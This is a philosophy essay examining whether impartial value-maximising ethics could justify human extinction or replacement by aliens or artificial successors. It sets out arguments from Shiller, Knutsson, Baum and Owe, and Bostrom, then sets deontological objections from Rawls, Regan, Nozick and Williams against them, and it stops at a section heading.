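Baum (2010), in *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter*, asked what might happen if two civilisations met and at least one of them valued everyone equally. The answer depends on whether they need the same resources, whether they value the same things, whether they are equally good at producing those things, and whether one could destroy the other. If they need different resources, they may ignore each other. If they need the same resources and value the same things, the less efficient civilisation may have a reason to sacrifice itself. Ours would probably be the less efficient one, because it is very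 young by astronomical standards and any other we meet is likely to be much older.

The race to self-destruct, in which each civilisation tries to die first for the sake of the other, requires them to value different things. Suppose a unit of resources yields 3 units of happiness if the aliens have it and 1 if humans do, but 2 units of ecological flourishing with the aliens and 4 with humans. Humans care only about happiness and the aliens only about ecosystems. Each civilisation then wants the other to have everything, and whichever dies first gets the outcome it wants. This altruism is strange, because the winner leaves the other civilisation in a world that the other thinks is worse. If they split the resources equally, each unit would yield 2 units of happiness and 3 of flourishing on average. Each civilisation could expect the same from a race it had an even chance of winning, so they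 might as well share and let everyone live.

Aliens who value everyone equally might also kill us without our consent. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, point out that people associate impartial ethics with peace because human populations are all broadly similar. War makes nearly everyone unhappy, so anyone who wants to maximise human happiness will usually avoid it. This may not hold for aliens, because they may be too different from us. If they valued lives, they might be able to support more lives by destroying us and using our resources more efficiently.

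Even aliens who valued civilisations for their own sake might attack. They would prefer ours to survive, other things being equal, but they might see our rapid expansion as a threat to other civilisations and doubt that we could change. They would then have a reason to strike early, since a civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. Baum and colleagues suggest that our greenhouse gases might already reveal this expansion to distant observers, though they do not estimate how likely such an attack is.

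The online essay *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* explains why aliens would weaken one impartial reason to protect humanity, the good lives our descendants could lead. If aliens' lives count as much as ours and they could settle the galaxy too, another civilisation would fill the space we left, and most of what humanity gained by expanding would be that civilisation's loss.

Baum uses these encounters to test how we treat other species. People who think human superiority entitles us to eat animals would have to accept that superior aliens may eat us. He also thinks such encounters make Nozick's "utility monster" less hypothetical. This imaginary creature gets so much more happiness than people do from everything it consumes that utilitarians would have to feed it whatever they have, including themselves.

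### Artificial successors

Shiller thinks we may be able to create artificial minds better than our own. He assumes that we will be able to make them resemble ours in any morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human faults such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and physical decline with age. Human lives take a lot of land, energy and effort to sustain, and he argues for letting humanity die out once the same resources could support much better artificial lives.

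Shiller starts from the familiar principle that we should not benefit ourselves by imposing far greater burdens on future generations. He derives from it a less familiar duty to give them a much better world when the sacrifice for us is comparatively small. Both apply even if our choice changes who is born. Suppose we keep burning coal, and people in two centuries suffer from the heat. Our choice will also have affected who met whom and when they had children, so those people would not have existed if we had stopped. They cannot complain that we made them worse off, but we still seem to have done wrong. Shiller infers that our duty must be to avoid choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, the duty should also apply when the better future is better than anything humans could provide.

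We could instead explain why burning the coal is wrong by saying that we owe it to anyone we bring into existence not to give them a life in which their basic needs go unmet. People who burn coal for profit may break this duty, while parents who have a healthy human child, when they could have had a happier artificial one, do not. We can therefore condemn the polluters without being obliged to create the best possible successors. Shiller says that few people accept that we owe future generations little, but this explanation does not imply that we do. It gives them strong claims on us, though not a claim to be replaced by somebody happier.

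Shiller considers three objections to his conclusion. The first is that imperfection gives life depth. He answers that we could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections were good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already. The second is that we could improve human beings instead. He replies that starting from scratch would probably be easier, and that even perfect humans would need food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller thinks artificial creatures could be more diverse than we are, and adds that we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities if the human species had a value of its own.

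The last suggestion, keeping a small human population in a reserve, may satisfy someone who values humanity as a rare species, but it would hardly satisfy anyone who cares about individual people. For example, a couple who wanted grandchildren would get little comfort from knowing that a few hundred strangers in the reserve still had some.

Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do. He leaves open whether we have an obligation to do it, and allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may let people go on having human children. Each generation could be smaller than the last, or people could raise artificial children instead of human ones; he does not propose forcing extinction on anyone or asking anyone to commit suicide. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should go further and eradicate all animal life on Earth for the same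 purpose, which would also end the suffering of wild animals.

The last human generation could still lose a great deal, but Shiller thinks it need not despair, because it would have the company of its artificial progeny. Danaher offers some support for this in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, where he argues that creating such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue in the universe after we die. But artificial offspring could add this meaning just as well if we also had human children, so Danaher's argument is not a reason to stop having human children.

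### Killing everyone or waiting a century

A maximiser has to compare Shiller's gradual extinction with a quicker one. Suppose humans produce 100 units of value in a century and their successors would produce 200 from the same resources. Gradual replacement takes a century, during which the mixed population produces 150 units. The table shows the totals over ten centuries, assuming everything goes to plan and the deaths cause no pain or fear.

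| Plan | First century | Next nine centuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep humans | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Replace humans gradually | 150 | 1,800 | 1,950 |
| Kill everyone and replace them at once | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

The maximiser must kill everyone, because the successors more than make up for the happiness that the victims lose by dying early. The totals already include that loss, and if she values only welfare, nothing else about the victims' deaths counts against killing them.

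Realistic uncertainty can reverse this result. Suppose the sudden plan has a 90 per cent chance of success and the gradual one 95 per cent, because it gives people time to notice mistakes. If failure leaves nothing of value, the expected totals are 1,800 and about 1,853, so the gradual plan is better. Over a hundred centuries, haste would still gain only 50 units out of 20,000, so an even smaller difference in reliability would justify patience. But this protects people only while the slower plan is more likely to succeed. If people were likely to change their minds halfway through and stop the replacement, the maximiser would have a reason to hurry.

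Public arguments about successors to humanity can easily blur this difference between killing and gradual succession. The Swedish utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has written that if we could create beings wiser, more peaceful and happier than we are, we should step down in their favour. He expects genetically improved people to come first and artificial intelligences later, and pictures a night sky where "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". The philosopher Simon Knutsson, who translates the passage, notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual change in mind, and says he is not aware of Tännsjö having defended killing people to bring it about.

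In 2025 the computer scientist Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to artificial intelligence, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He argued that humanity has no single authority that could prevent it, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and take it beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will then gain resources and power. He encouraged people to take pride in this. Like Tännsjö, he was describing a succession, not recommending a massacre. But even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't show that it would be good or that anyone should hasten it.

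Daniel Faggella, who organised a symposium on the subject, calls an intelligence a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future of life instead of us. This definition covers who should be in charge, but not what should happen to the people already alive. Others would prefer not to create anything that could take over. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Requiring public support would not rule out a voluntary succession, but it would make it harder for a small group to impose one.

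Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who worked on artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that people would fight over this. He called those who want to build godlike machines "Cosmists" and those determined to stop them "Terrans". The Terrans, believing the machines might exterminate humanity, would have to attack before the machines became too powerful. The Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves, and de Garis thought the war could kill billions. Baum and Owe observe that the two sides essentially give different answers to the Difficult Question. This makes the conflict unusually hard to settle with evidence, because the two sides could agree on everything the machines would do and still disagree about whether to build them.

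### Does utilitarianism require it?

Knutsson (2019) argues in *The world destruction argument* that traditional utilitarians, who count happiness as much as suffering, cannot easily escape the implication that killing everyone could be right. His paper is partly a defence of negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. Critics, many of whom prefer traditional utilitarianism, have long objected that a negative utilitarian would painlessly kill everyone if she could, since the dead do not suffer. Knutsson answers with two cases. In "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with beings whose total well-being would be greater, possibly only slightly. In "Suboptimal Paradise", the victims live in a world without any suffering, and the killer replaces them with beings who are a little happier still. Traditional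 utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in both cases.

Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because it gave no grounds for objecting to painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people took their place. Knutsson complains that philosophers have barely mentioned this argument since, but keep repeating the similar one against negative utilitarianism.

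Utilitarians could reply that replacement would not be so terrible, and a hopeful vision like Tännsjö's might make it more appealing. Knutsson answers that killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an animal in agony or a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder. Creating extra happiness does not seem a good enough reason to kill. Someone can agree with him on this without accepting his more surprising claim that there is no positive well-being, only relief from what is bad.

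A utilitarian might also say that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice, because the plan could fail and because people achieve more by cooperating. Knutsson accepts that a careful and peaceful approach is plausibly best, but he thinks somebody may one day be confident enough in a machine's values for the calculation to favour killing everyone. The utilitarian could still reply that we do the most good by following ordinary moral rules instead of calculating. Knutsson points out that the killing could still be right by the theory's own standard, whatever rules people had learned to follow. And if calculation is ever appropriate, it seems appropriate for a decision with such high stakes.

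In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, an online discussion of the paper, one participant says he is unusually sympathetic to consequentialism but rejects replacement. He finds the contractarian objection, that morality should rest on terms people could agree to, much stronger than the utilitarian case. He also thinks utilitarians should commit in advance not to harm everyone else, because they can achieve more through agreements than through conflict. Knutsson asks what would happen if the leader of a totalitarian world had never made such a commitment and no longer needed anyone's cooperation. The participant concedes that, if we assume away every practical consideration, such a leader would commit atrocities, and says this gives everyone else a reason to keep people like him out of power.

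A strict utilitarian could not always follow this sensible advice. If the leader's plan really would produce the most well-being, utilitarianism implies that resisting him is wrong. The reason to resist must come from another source, such as the contractarian principle the participant already accepts.

Another contributor tries to avoid the contractarian objection by supposing that nearly everyone is a utilitarian and that humans replace themselves voluntarily. Someone else replies that this is not nearly as repugnant, because these people would be acting on their own beliefs and would not necessarily be harming anyone else. Many people will agree, which suggests that they object to Suboptimal Earth mainly because somebody kills people who want to live. But a few people would not be utilitarians, and the theory gives no special weight to their refusal to be replaced.

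### Whose side are we on?

In "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, the philosopher Bernard Williams rejects the demand that we justify our concern for human beings from a standpoint outside humanity. The demand assumes that the universe has a point of view from which humans are either important or unimportant. Williams thinks there is no such point of view, so we can care more about humans without claiming that they matter more to the universe. In his view, the fact that someone is human can be reason enough to help them.

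Williams imagines that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens arrive, study us and conclude that the world would be better without us. Some humans are persuaded and want to help. Williams thinks the right question to ask these people is which side they are on. The aliens' arguments might be excellent by the aliens' own standards, but he sees no reason why humans must share those standards.

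Peter Singer, whose attack on speciesism is one of Williams's targets, replied that people ask the same question in racial and religious conflicts, where it serves to silence anyone who doubts the cause. Williams thought racism was different because racists rarely treat a person's colour alone as a sufficient reason, and usually make up a further claim about intelligence or character. But a racist who made no such claim and appealed only to loyalty would still be wrong, so loyalty cannot justify every treatment of outsiders.

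It may, however, justify resistance without justifying aggression. The aliens propose to kill us, and we could defend ourselves without thinking we were superior to them, just as someone attacked by a murderer doesn't have to prove her worth before fighting back. Williams's question is less useful against Shiller. If humans had raised and loved artificial children, some people would be on those children's side, and asking who "we" are would not settle whether people should also have human children.

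### The value of what already exists

Human extinction would be terrible partly because everyone would die. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think the billions of deaths are not all that would make it so terrible, though they agree less on why. Better successors would make up for the rest of the loss if it is the happiness of future generations, but not if it is the end of this particular species, with its languages, jokes and arguments.

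The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a general attitude of this kind in "Rescuing Conservatism". He thought we have reason to keep a valuable thing because it exists and is valuable, even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. Someone who loves an old college building need not want to demolish it for a slightly finer one. Cohen did not think this reason always wins. In the worked example, if existing value counted for 50 per cent more, humanity's 1,000 units would count as 1,500, still less than the successors' 1,950. The extra weight would have to be at least 95 per cent to protect humanity from the gradual plan, and successors ten times as good would outweigh humanity even then. The attitude therefore works better against Suboptimal Paradise, where the gain is slight, than against an enormous improvement.

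Cohen's view also raises a doubt about the Difficult Question itself. Baum and Owe ask about replacements that are superior in "all" morally relevant respects. If having existed for a long time, or being what people already love, is morally relevant, a new creature cannot be superior in that respect when it first appears. No replacement would then meet the question's condition, and someone could refuse every replacement while accepting that better things are better. The question stays open only if we assume that the relevant qualities are all ones a replacement could share, which is much of what Cohen's conservative would dispute.

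Shiller is unconvinced by the version of this argument that appeals to naturalness. He says that artificial creatures could never be natural, by definition, but that making naturalness a chief virtue would be ad hoc. He is right that it would be odd to care about naturalness only when our own species is at stake. But people keep old buildings, paintings and wedding rings when better ones are available, so a preference for what already exists is not an ad hoc way to defend humanity.

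### Keeping the Earth and transforming the rest

Baum and Owe propose a compromise they call the Earth-Cosmos Binary. Humans and other Earth life would keep the Earth and some region around it. Everything else within reach would undergo "radical optimisation", which means rearranging it completely to satisfy some moral standard as fully as possible. They leave open where the boundary goes, which standard applies beyond it, and what people do inside it.

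Nick Bostrom had suggested something similar in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considered using AI to turn almost the whole accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, while reserving the Milky Way for humans and other Earth life. The participant in the online discussion who rejected replacement cites this proposal and thinks it would be absurdly overconfident to refuse existing beings even one galaxy out of billions.

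The compromise gives up little because the universe is so large. Baum and Owe cite estimates of 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> stars in the Milky Way and 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> galaxies in the universe. If other galaxies have about as many stars as ours, the universe has 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> stars. We may not be able to reach most of them, so the table also shows how much we would give up for the reserve if we could reach only one galaxy in a thousand, or only our own.

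| What humans keep | Share of stars if all are within reach | If one galaxy in 1,000 is within reach | If only the Milky Way is within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Solar System | 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> |
| The Milky Way | 1 in 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> | All of them |

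Reserving the Solar System for humans would leave almost all of the reachable universe to transform, whether or not we can reach other galaxies. Bostrom's version, which reserves the Milky Way, would also leave almost all of it if we can reach other galaxies, but nothing if we cannot. Humans would not give up much by keeping only the Solar System, since they have so far sent only five probes on paths out of it.

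These figures also undermine Shiller's assumption that humans and artificial creatures would compete for the Earth's resources, so that every human life uses resources that artificial creatures could have used. If the artificial creatures could use other stars, the Earth's resources would be a tiny part of what was available, and people could go on having children there.

Baum and Owe add that humans could also leave reserves around beings elsewhere, who may have as strong a claim to their planets as we have to ours. Anyone who hopes that impartial aliens would spare the Earth should be willing to spare the aliens' planets too. The successors might also discover, after transforming the nearest stars, that they could have done better, and so face a Difficult Question of their own. Baum and Owe suggest that they too could keep what they had and use the improved design further out, which would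 eventually surround the Earth with rings of successively better worlds. A strict maximiser would instead replace each generation of successors, including the one that replaced humanity, as soon as a sufficiently better design became available.

### Why a strict maximiser would refuse

If many stars are within reach, transforming all of them except the Sun would give up only a small share of the possible value, but that share could still be enormous. Baum estimates that structures collecting all of the Sun's radiation might support a civilisation a billion times larger than the Earth can. Let a transformed star be worth 1, and the Solar System in its present state be worth h, which is less than 1. If there are N stars within reach, transforming all of them is worth N, while leaving the Solar System as it is and transforming the rest is worth N − 1 + h. This compromise is worse by 1 − h however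 large N is, so someone who must choose the best outcome cannot justify it by saying that the loss is proportionally small.

Baum and Owe think this reasoning is sound if one accepts its premises. They have some sympathy for it and, although they find the case for their compromise compelling, say they cannot definitively reject full optimisation. One could resist the reasoning by claiming that preserving the Earth has value of its own, greater than anything that would come from transforming it. This is most plausible for the Earth because of its life. The compromise would then be the best outcome, so a maximiser would choose it. But this changes the theory of value, and someone who counts only welfare will not agree.

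They also recommend the reserve as a hedge in case the transformation goes wrong. A machine instructed to maximise happiness might, for example, fill the universe with worthless smiley faces. This is a good reason for most people to keep the reserve, but a weak one for a maximiser. If the transformation has a chance q of failing everywhere and leaving nothing of value, transforming the Solar System is worth 1 − q on average, while keeping it is worth h. If h is a billionth, keeping it is better only when failure is almost certain. The hedge becomes much more valuable if the survivors could learn from the failure and try again with the other stars, but the failure might leave them nothing to work with.

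The prospect of war gives a maximiser a better reason to compromise. People who expect to lose the Earth may fight, perhaps with nuclear weapons, which could prevent anyone from ever transforming anything. The Earth is such a small part of the universe that a maximiser would gain almost nothing by fighting for it. If N is 10<sup>22</sup>, the reserve is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of losing everything by more than about one in 10<sup>22</sup>, and almost any risk of war is greater than that.

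However, this reason lasts only as long as the people on Earth can fight. Once the maximisers have secured the rest of the universe, the people on Earth are no longer a threat, and transforming the Solar System would add another 1 − h. A maximiser would keep her promise only if breaking it had some further bad effect, or if she had already made herself unable to break it. As the participant in the online discussion says, convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit themselves in advance. Knutsson doubts that we can count on such a commitment from everyone who might one day have this power.

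## Objections from the standing of persons

A maximiser who spares the Earth only while its people can still fight back treats them as an obstacle. Many philosophers would say she is wrong about what she owes them, and that no theory of value could excuse this. These philosophers reject premise (3), that the right act is the one that produces the most value. If they are right, someone can value forests, variety or logical depth as highly as she likes without ever being obliged to kill anyone for them.

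### One person's loss and another's gain

People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as when they put up with a painful operation. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, suggests that the most natural route to utilitarianism is to apply the same reasoning to a whole society. We imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and arranges things to satisfy them as fully as possible. Rawls objects that this merges many people into one, and concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

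1. Within one life, a gain can make up for a loss because the same person has both.
2. When one person loses and another gains, nobody has both.
3. Nothing else about the gain makes up for the loss.

Therefore, a larger gain to others does not by itself justify imposing a loss on someone.

Under this objection, the planner in the near-copy case acts wrongly by balancing one community's deaths against another's enrichment. The cull is also wrong, as is replacement if anyone forces it on people. Nozick put the point more bluntly than Rawls, writing that "there is no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide).

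A utilitarian can reject the third step. When a lifeboat can reach either five drowning people or one, most of us would send it to the five because we think each of them matters as much as the one, not because we think of them as a single large person. The number of people saved can therefore justify a loss even when nobody compensates the person who bears it. This is a good reply, but the crew does not use the one person's death to save the others, whereas the planner kills people for their land. The separateness of persons does not show that adding up gains and losses is always wrong, so the objection also needs a claim about what we may do to people. Rawls would agree that totals can matter, since he says a theory that ignored consequences "would simply be irrational, crazy".

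Rawls's claim that utilitarianism extends one person's prudence to a whole society is a stronger objection when the value is impersonal. The analogy with prudence gives some support to a planner who adds up satisfactions, because each satisfaction is somebody's, but none to a planner who adds up logical depth, which need not be good for anyone. A person who keeps a promise when breaking it would produce slightly more good overall is not obviously irrational. This counts against another argument the second planner could make, which Rawls admits is tempting, that rationality means maximising something and so morality must mean maximising the good.

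### Cups and their contents

Tom Regan accused the land ethic of environmental fascism. He also thought utilitarians treat people and animals as mere receptacles, which he compared to caring about what is in a cup and not about the cup. If only the drink matters, we lose nothing by smashing a cup as long as we pour at least as much into another.

1. If only what people contain or produce has value, it is an improvement to destroy one person and create another who contains slightly more.
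2. This is not an improvement that could justify killing her.

Therefore, either people have value beyond what they contain, or the right act is not always the one that produces the most value.

The argument applies most directly to replacement, where humans would die so that beings capable of holding more value could take their place. It also applies to the near-copy case, since the planner regards the duplicate community as another holder of the same value. Regan proposed instead that every "subject of a life", a creature with desires, memories and a sense of its own future, has an inherent value equal to any other's. He held that this value does not rise with happiness and that we should not treat it as a quantity to maximise.

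Richard Yetter Chappell has defended utilitarians against the charge that they treat people as interchangeable. He argues that they can treat each person's welfare as a separate good, not as a portion of one big good. Someone who can save only one of two children should then regret the other's death as a loss in its own right, whereas nobody regrets leaving behind one of two identical banknotes. This answers the complaint about utilitarians' attitudes, but it does not change what they do. They would still kill someone when doing so produced a greater sum of these separate goods, although they would regret the death more.

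The objection is harder for a maximiser of complexity to answer than for a maximiser of happiness. Happiness is at least good for the person who has it, but most of what makes a person deep, such as the long history in her DNA, may do nothing for her, in which case she would be a vessel for something she cannot experience.

### Rights as limits on action

Rights theorists argue that side constraints limit what we may do to people. Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2022) explains that Nozick based these constraints on "the fact of our separate existences". Each settler in the cull has only one life. Killing her for the forest treats that life as available for other purposes, which nobody may do without her consent. The authorities therefore may not kill her, however valuable the forest is. The same reasoning forbids the planner's scheme and an imposed replacement, but it does not forbid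 a replacement that everybody freely accepts.

The standard reply is that constraints look irrational even to someone who cares about rights. If a gang will murder five settlers unless the authorities kill a sixth, who is innocent, the constraint forbids the killing even though more people's rights will then be violated. Defenders answer that a right expresses a person's status as someone whom others may not use, rather than how bad that person's death would be. If the authorities were permitted to kill one person to prevent five murders, everyone, including the five, would be someone whom others may use in this way. This explains how the constraint works, but a sceptic can still ask why the status should matter so much, since most of us would rather stay alive than have it.

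Reason's review of Nozick's book, *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, objects that he largely bypasses the question of where rights come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* raises the sharper difficulty that most animals have separate existences too. If separateness is enough for rights, wildlife managers are not permitted to shoot deer.

Nozick considered, without fully endorsing, a view he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". *‘Utilitarianism for animals: deontology for people’ and the doing/allowing distinction* (2021) describes it as the view that we should maximise the happiness of all living beings, subject to stringent constraints on what we do to humans. Its defenders usually say that humans have something deer lack, such as autonomy or rationality. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about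 animals?*, report Shelly Kagan's objection that all such properties come in degrees. Deer might therefore have weaker rights rather than none. But if capacities determine the strength of rights, humanity's successors might have stronger rights than we do, and anyone who thinks we may kill deer to save people must explain why those successors could not kill us to save themselves.

### The utility monster

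Nozick's utility monster, which gets more happiness from resources than anyone else does, is a problem for any theory on which resources should go wherever they do the most good. Suppose a man gets 1 unit of welfare from each unit of food and a monster gets 99. If only the total matters, the monster should have all the food and the man should starve. Most people find this unacceptable and infer that the theory is false. If they are right, replacement is wrong too, because the successors are in effect a population of monsters, each getting more out of the Earth than a human would. The third community in the near-copy case may also be a monster, if it is better than its neighbours at turning land into complexity.

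Derek Parfit replied that we cannot really imagine a life millions of times better than ours, so our reaction to the utility monster is poor evidence. This may be true of a single enormously happy being, but the reply doesn't apply to a large population of moderately happy beings, which is easy to imagine, or to a machine that stores deep strings.

Another reply gives extra weight to the worse off. Suppose a life at welfare level w contributes √w to the value of the world, and the man and the monster have 100 units of food between them. If the monster gets everything, its welfare is 9,900 and the value is about 99.5. The best division leaves the man 1 unit, which gives him a welfare of 1 and the monster 9,801, for a value of 1 + 99 = 100. But if the man needs 10 units to survive, he still dies. Priority for the worse off therefore softens the conclusion but does not guarantee anyone a minimum.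 It is also hard to apply to the cull, since it makes little sense to ask whether a forest is worse off than a village.

### Who has to do the killing

In 1973 Bernard Williams, who later defended the human prejudice, imagined a traveller called Jim. Jim arrives in a South American village where a captain is about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot the other. Williams thought Jim probably should, but he rejected the utilitarian view that this is obviously right.

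Bernard Williams objected that, if we must always maximise value, a person is as responsible for the deaths he fails to prevent as for the deaths he causes. His deepest commitments, including any commitment not to kill, then count as one more item in the total, and he must drop them whenever doing so would produce a better total. Williams thought that nobody can live like this and keep his integrity, because his actions would no longer come from what he cares about. He concluded that a theory requiring this is mistaken about what it is to be an agent.

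In the cull, only the official who has to shoot the settlers can raise this objection. It gives him a reason to refuse, but it does not explain what is wrong from the settlers' point of view. In the replacement case everyone can raise it, because a person who gives up having children, or agrees to die, abandons most of what her life was about.

The utilitarian can ask why Jim's feelings about himself should matter more than nineteen lives. This is a powerful reply in the village, because the captives are begging him to accept. It is weaker in the cull, where an official who refuses isn't putting his scruples before other people's lives, because the only people whose lives depend on his decision are the ones he would shoot.

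### Asking too much

A related objection is that premise (3) is false because it is too demanding. It requires people to give up everything they care about whenever this would produce slightly more value, and according to the objection, morality does not require that. If so, nobody could have a duty to die, or to remain childless, to make room for better successors. But the objection does little to show that it would be wrong for others to kill the settlers or the duplicate community.

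*‘Utilitarianism for animals: deontology for people’* connects the two complaints by arguing that people matter both as potential victims, which creates constraints on killing them, and as agents, which creates permissions not to do the most good. Anyone who accepts the constraints should accept the permissions too.

The demandingness objection is usually raised against a duty to give money to the poor. David Sobel replies that a morality that lets the rich keep their money demands a great deal of the poor, who have to go without food or medicine. He argues that people who call only the first cost a "demand" have already assumed that it is worse to take something from a person than to leave her without it. This is a serious reply when someone does go without. But if humans decline to make way for happier beings, those beings never exist, so they aren't deprived of anything. Nor is a dead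 galaxy harmed if nobody organises it into something deeper. A demand to sacrifice ourselves for impersonal value is therefore harder to defend than a demand to give to charity, even when the amount of value at stake is the same.

### When nobody gains

Other complaints against sacrifice also become stronger when the gain is impersonal. In an ordinary trade-off, the people who would have benefited from the sacrifice can complain if the victim is spared. If a surgeon refuses to kill a healthy woman for her organs, the patients who needed them can ask why she should live and not them. The table shows who could make such a complaint in the three test cases.

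| Case | Who loses | Who gains | Who could complain if nobody made the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cull | The settlers | The forest's animals | The animals, through somebody speaking for them |
| The cull, if only plants are at risk | The settlers | Nobody | Nobody |
| The near-copy case | One community | The third community | Members of the third community |
| Replacement | All humans | The new beings | Nobody, because the new beings would never exist |

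If only plants are at risk, the authorities would wrong nobody by leaving a settler alone. The forest's destruction could still be a great loss, but the authorities could not justify her death to her by pointing to someone else with as strong a claim as hers.

The person-affecting view goes further and denies that the forest's destruction is a loss at all, unless it is bad for someone. The best-known argument for this restriction comes from a debate about equality. Suppose half of a population has a welfare level of 10 and the other half has 5, and a disaster then brings everyone down to 5. The disaster removes the inequality, but it makes half the people much worse off and nobody better off. If equality is good in itself, the disaster has made the world better in one respect. Many people find that conclusion absurd, and Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. One explanation is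 that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for someone in some respect.

If applied consistently, this principle would rule out the premise that the universe has impersonal value. It would count against the value of beauty that no one sees, depth that no one uses and variety that benefits nobody, just as it counts against the value of equality. The philosopher Larry Temkin rejects the principle. He has said that blinding everyone who can see would make the world better in one respect, since sight would be equally distributed, but that this gives nobody adequate reason to do it. A holist could take the same consistent position and say that killing the settlers would be better in one respect but far worse overall. However, a holist who maximises value can say this only if the forest's value is too small to outweigh the harm of killing them.

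Parfit's non-identity problem is a serious objection to the person-affecting restriction. A fourteen-year-old girl wants a child now. If she has one, its life will go fairly well, say at level 40. If she waits ten years, she will have a different child, whose life will go better, at level 70. Most people think she has a reason to wait for the sake of her child. But having a child now does not make that child worse off, since it would never have existed if she had waited, and the later child is not harmed by never existing. So on a strict person-affecting view, having a child now is not worse, at least as far as the children are concerned. By the same reasoning, the people in Shiller's argument who burn coal, and thereby change who is born, do not make things worse for those born later.

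Some philosophers avoid this by holding that existence can benefit a person. The girl would then have a reason to wait, because the later child would receive a greater benefit than the earlier one. But humanity's successors would also benefit from existing, so replacing humanity would benefit someone. It is difficult to find a principle about benefits on which the coal-burners act wrongly but humans have no reason to let successors replace them.

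It is better to limit what can justify killing and leave the ranking of outcomes alone. We could accept that a world with the forest is better than a world without it, even if it is better for nobody, and still hold that no one may kill an unwilling person for a gain to which nobody has a claim. The girl would still have her reason to wait, because waiting kills no one, but the authorities could not shoot anybody to save plants. This side constraint depends on nobody having a claim to the gain, so it doesn't settle the near-copy case, where the gain goes to people. Anyone who wants to protect the duplicate community must also rely on the objections that apply when people gain.

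### Making room for rights

A maximiser might prefer to keep premise (3) and change the theory of value so that it counts violations of rights as bad in themselves. Suppose the cull would kill 100 settlers, and each killing is as bad as ten ordinary deaths because it violates a right. The cull is then wrong if the forest is worth 500 lives, since the killings are as bad as 1,000 deaths, but right if the forest is worth 2,000. The extra weight makes killing harder to justify but doesn't rule it out. It also gives the authorities a reason to kill one innocent person to prevent two murders, since the killing counts as 10 deaths and the murders as 20. The theory also becomes less simple. Rawls points out that a classical maximising theory defines the good without mentioning the right, and then defines the right as producing the most good. A theory that counts injustice as a bad outcome needs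 an account of justice before it can define the good.

Duties can also be agent-relative, giving different people different aims. The official would aim not to kill anyone *himself*, rather than to minimise killings overall. He could then refuse to shoot one settler even if his refusal led a gang to shoot five. But if he aimed to minimise his own killings, he should still shoot one person today to avoid shooting two tomorrow. To rule this out, his duty would have to apply to each killing at the moment he is about to do it, which makes it very like a side constraint. Some philosophers would describe even this as maximising, with each person ranking outcomes from her own position. They can, but the argument for sacrifice needs a single value V that is the same for everyone, so this kind of maximising does not lead to its conclusion.

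Many people who believe in constraints also think that these constraints give way when enough is at stake. It seems fanatical to let a city die to avoid killing one person. According to Kahane and Caviola, Kagan measures the strength of a right by how much good it takes to outweigh it. Any such threshold is open to the objection that it is arbitrary. If we may kill one person to save 1,000 but not to save 999, then the victim loses protection when one more person is in danger, even though that additional person's life is worth no more than anyone else's.

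Cosmic stakes create a worse problem, because they can exceed almost any threshold. If a right gives way once the good at stake is worth a million lives for each person killed, killing eight billion people would require a good worth 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> lives. If one star could support a billion times the Earth's present population, as Baum's estimate suggests, transforming it would be worth 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> lives, a thousand times the threshold. The right would then not forbid killing all of humanity if transforming the star required it.

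Raising the threshold does not help much. To protect everyone when 10<sup>22</sup> such stars are at stake, it would have to be at least 10<sup>31</sup> lives for each life taken. It would then be wrong to kill one person even to save everyone else on Earth. The prohibition on killing would be absolute in every human emergency, which is what the threshold was meant to avoid.

The more promising solution is to restrict what counts towards the threshold. Nozick's possible exception was for averting a "catastrophic moral horror", and a galaxy that stays lifeless is not a horror. If only disasters that would befall someone can outweigh a right, the value of filling the stars cannot, however large it is. This restriction protects humanity from being sacrificed for successors who do not yet exist, but not for a vast existing civilisation that would die without the Sun. It also gives preventing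 human extinction less weight than many people think it has, since most of the people it would save are future people who would otherwise never exist.

### What people think, and why it matters

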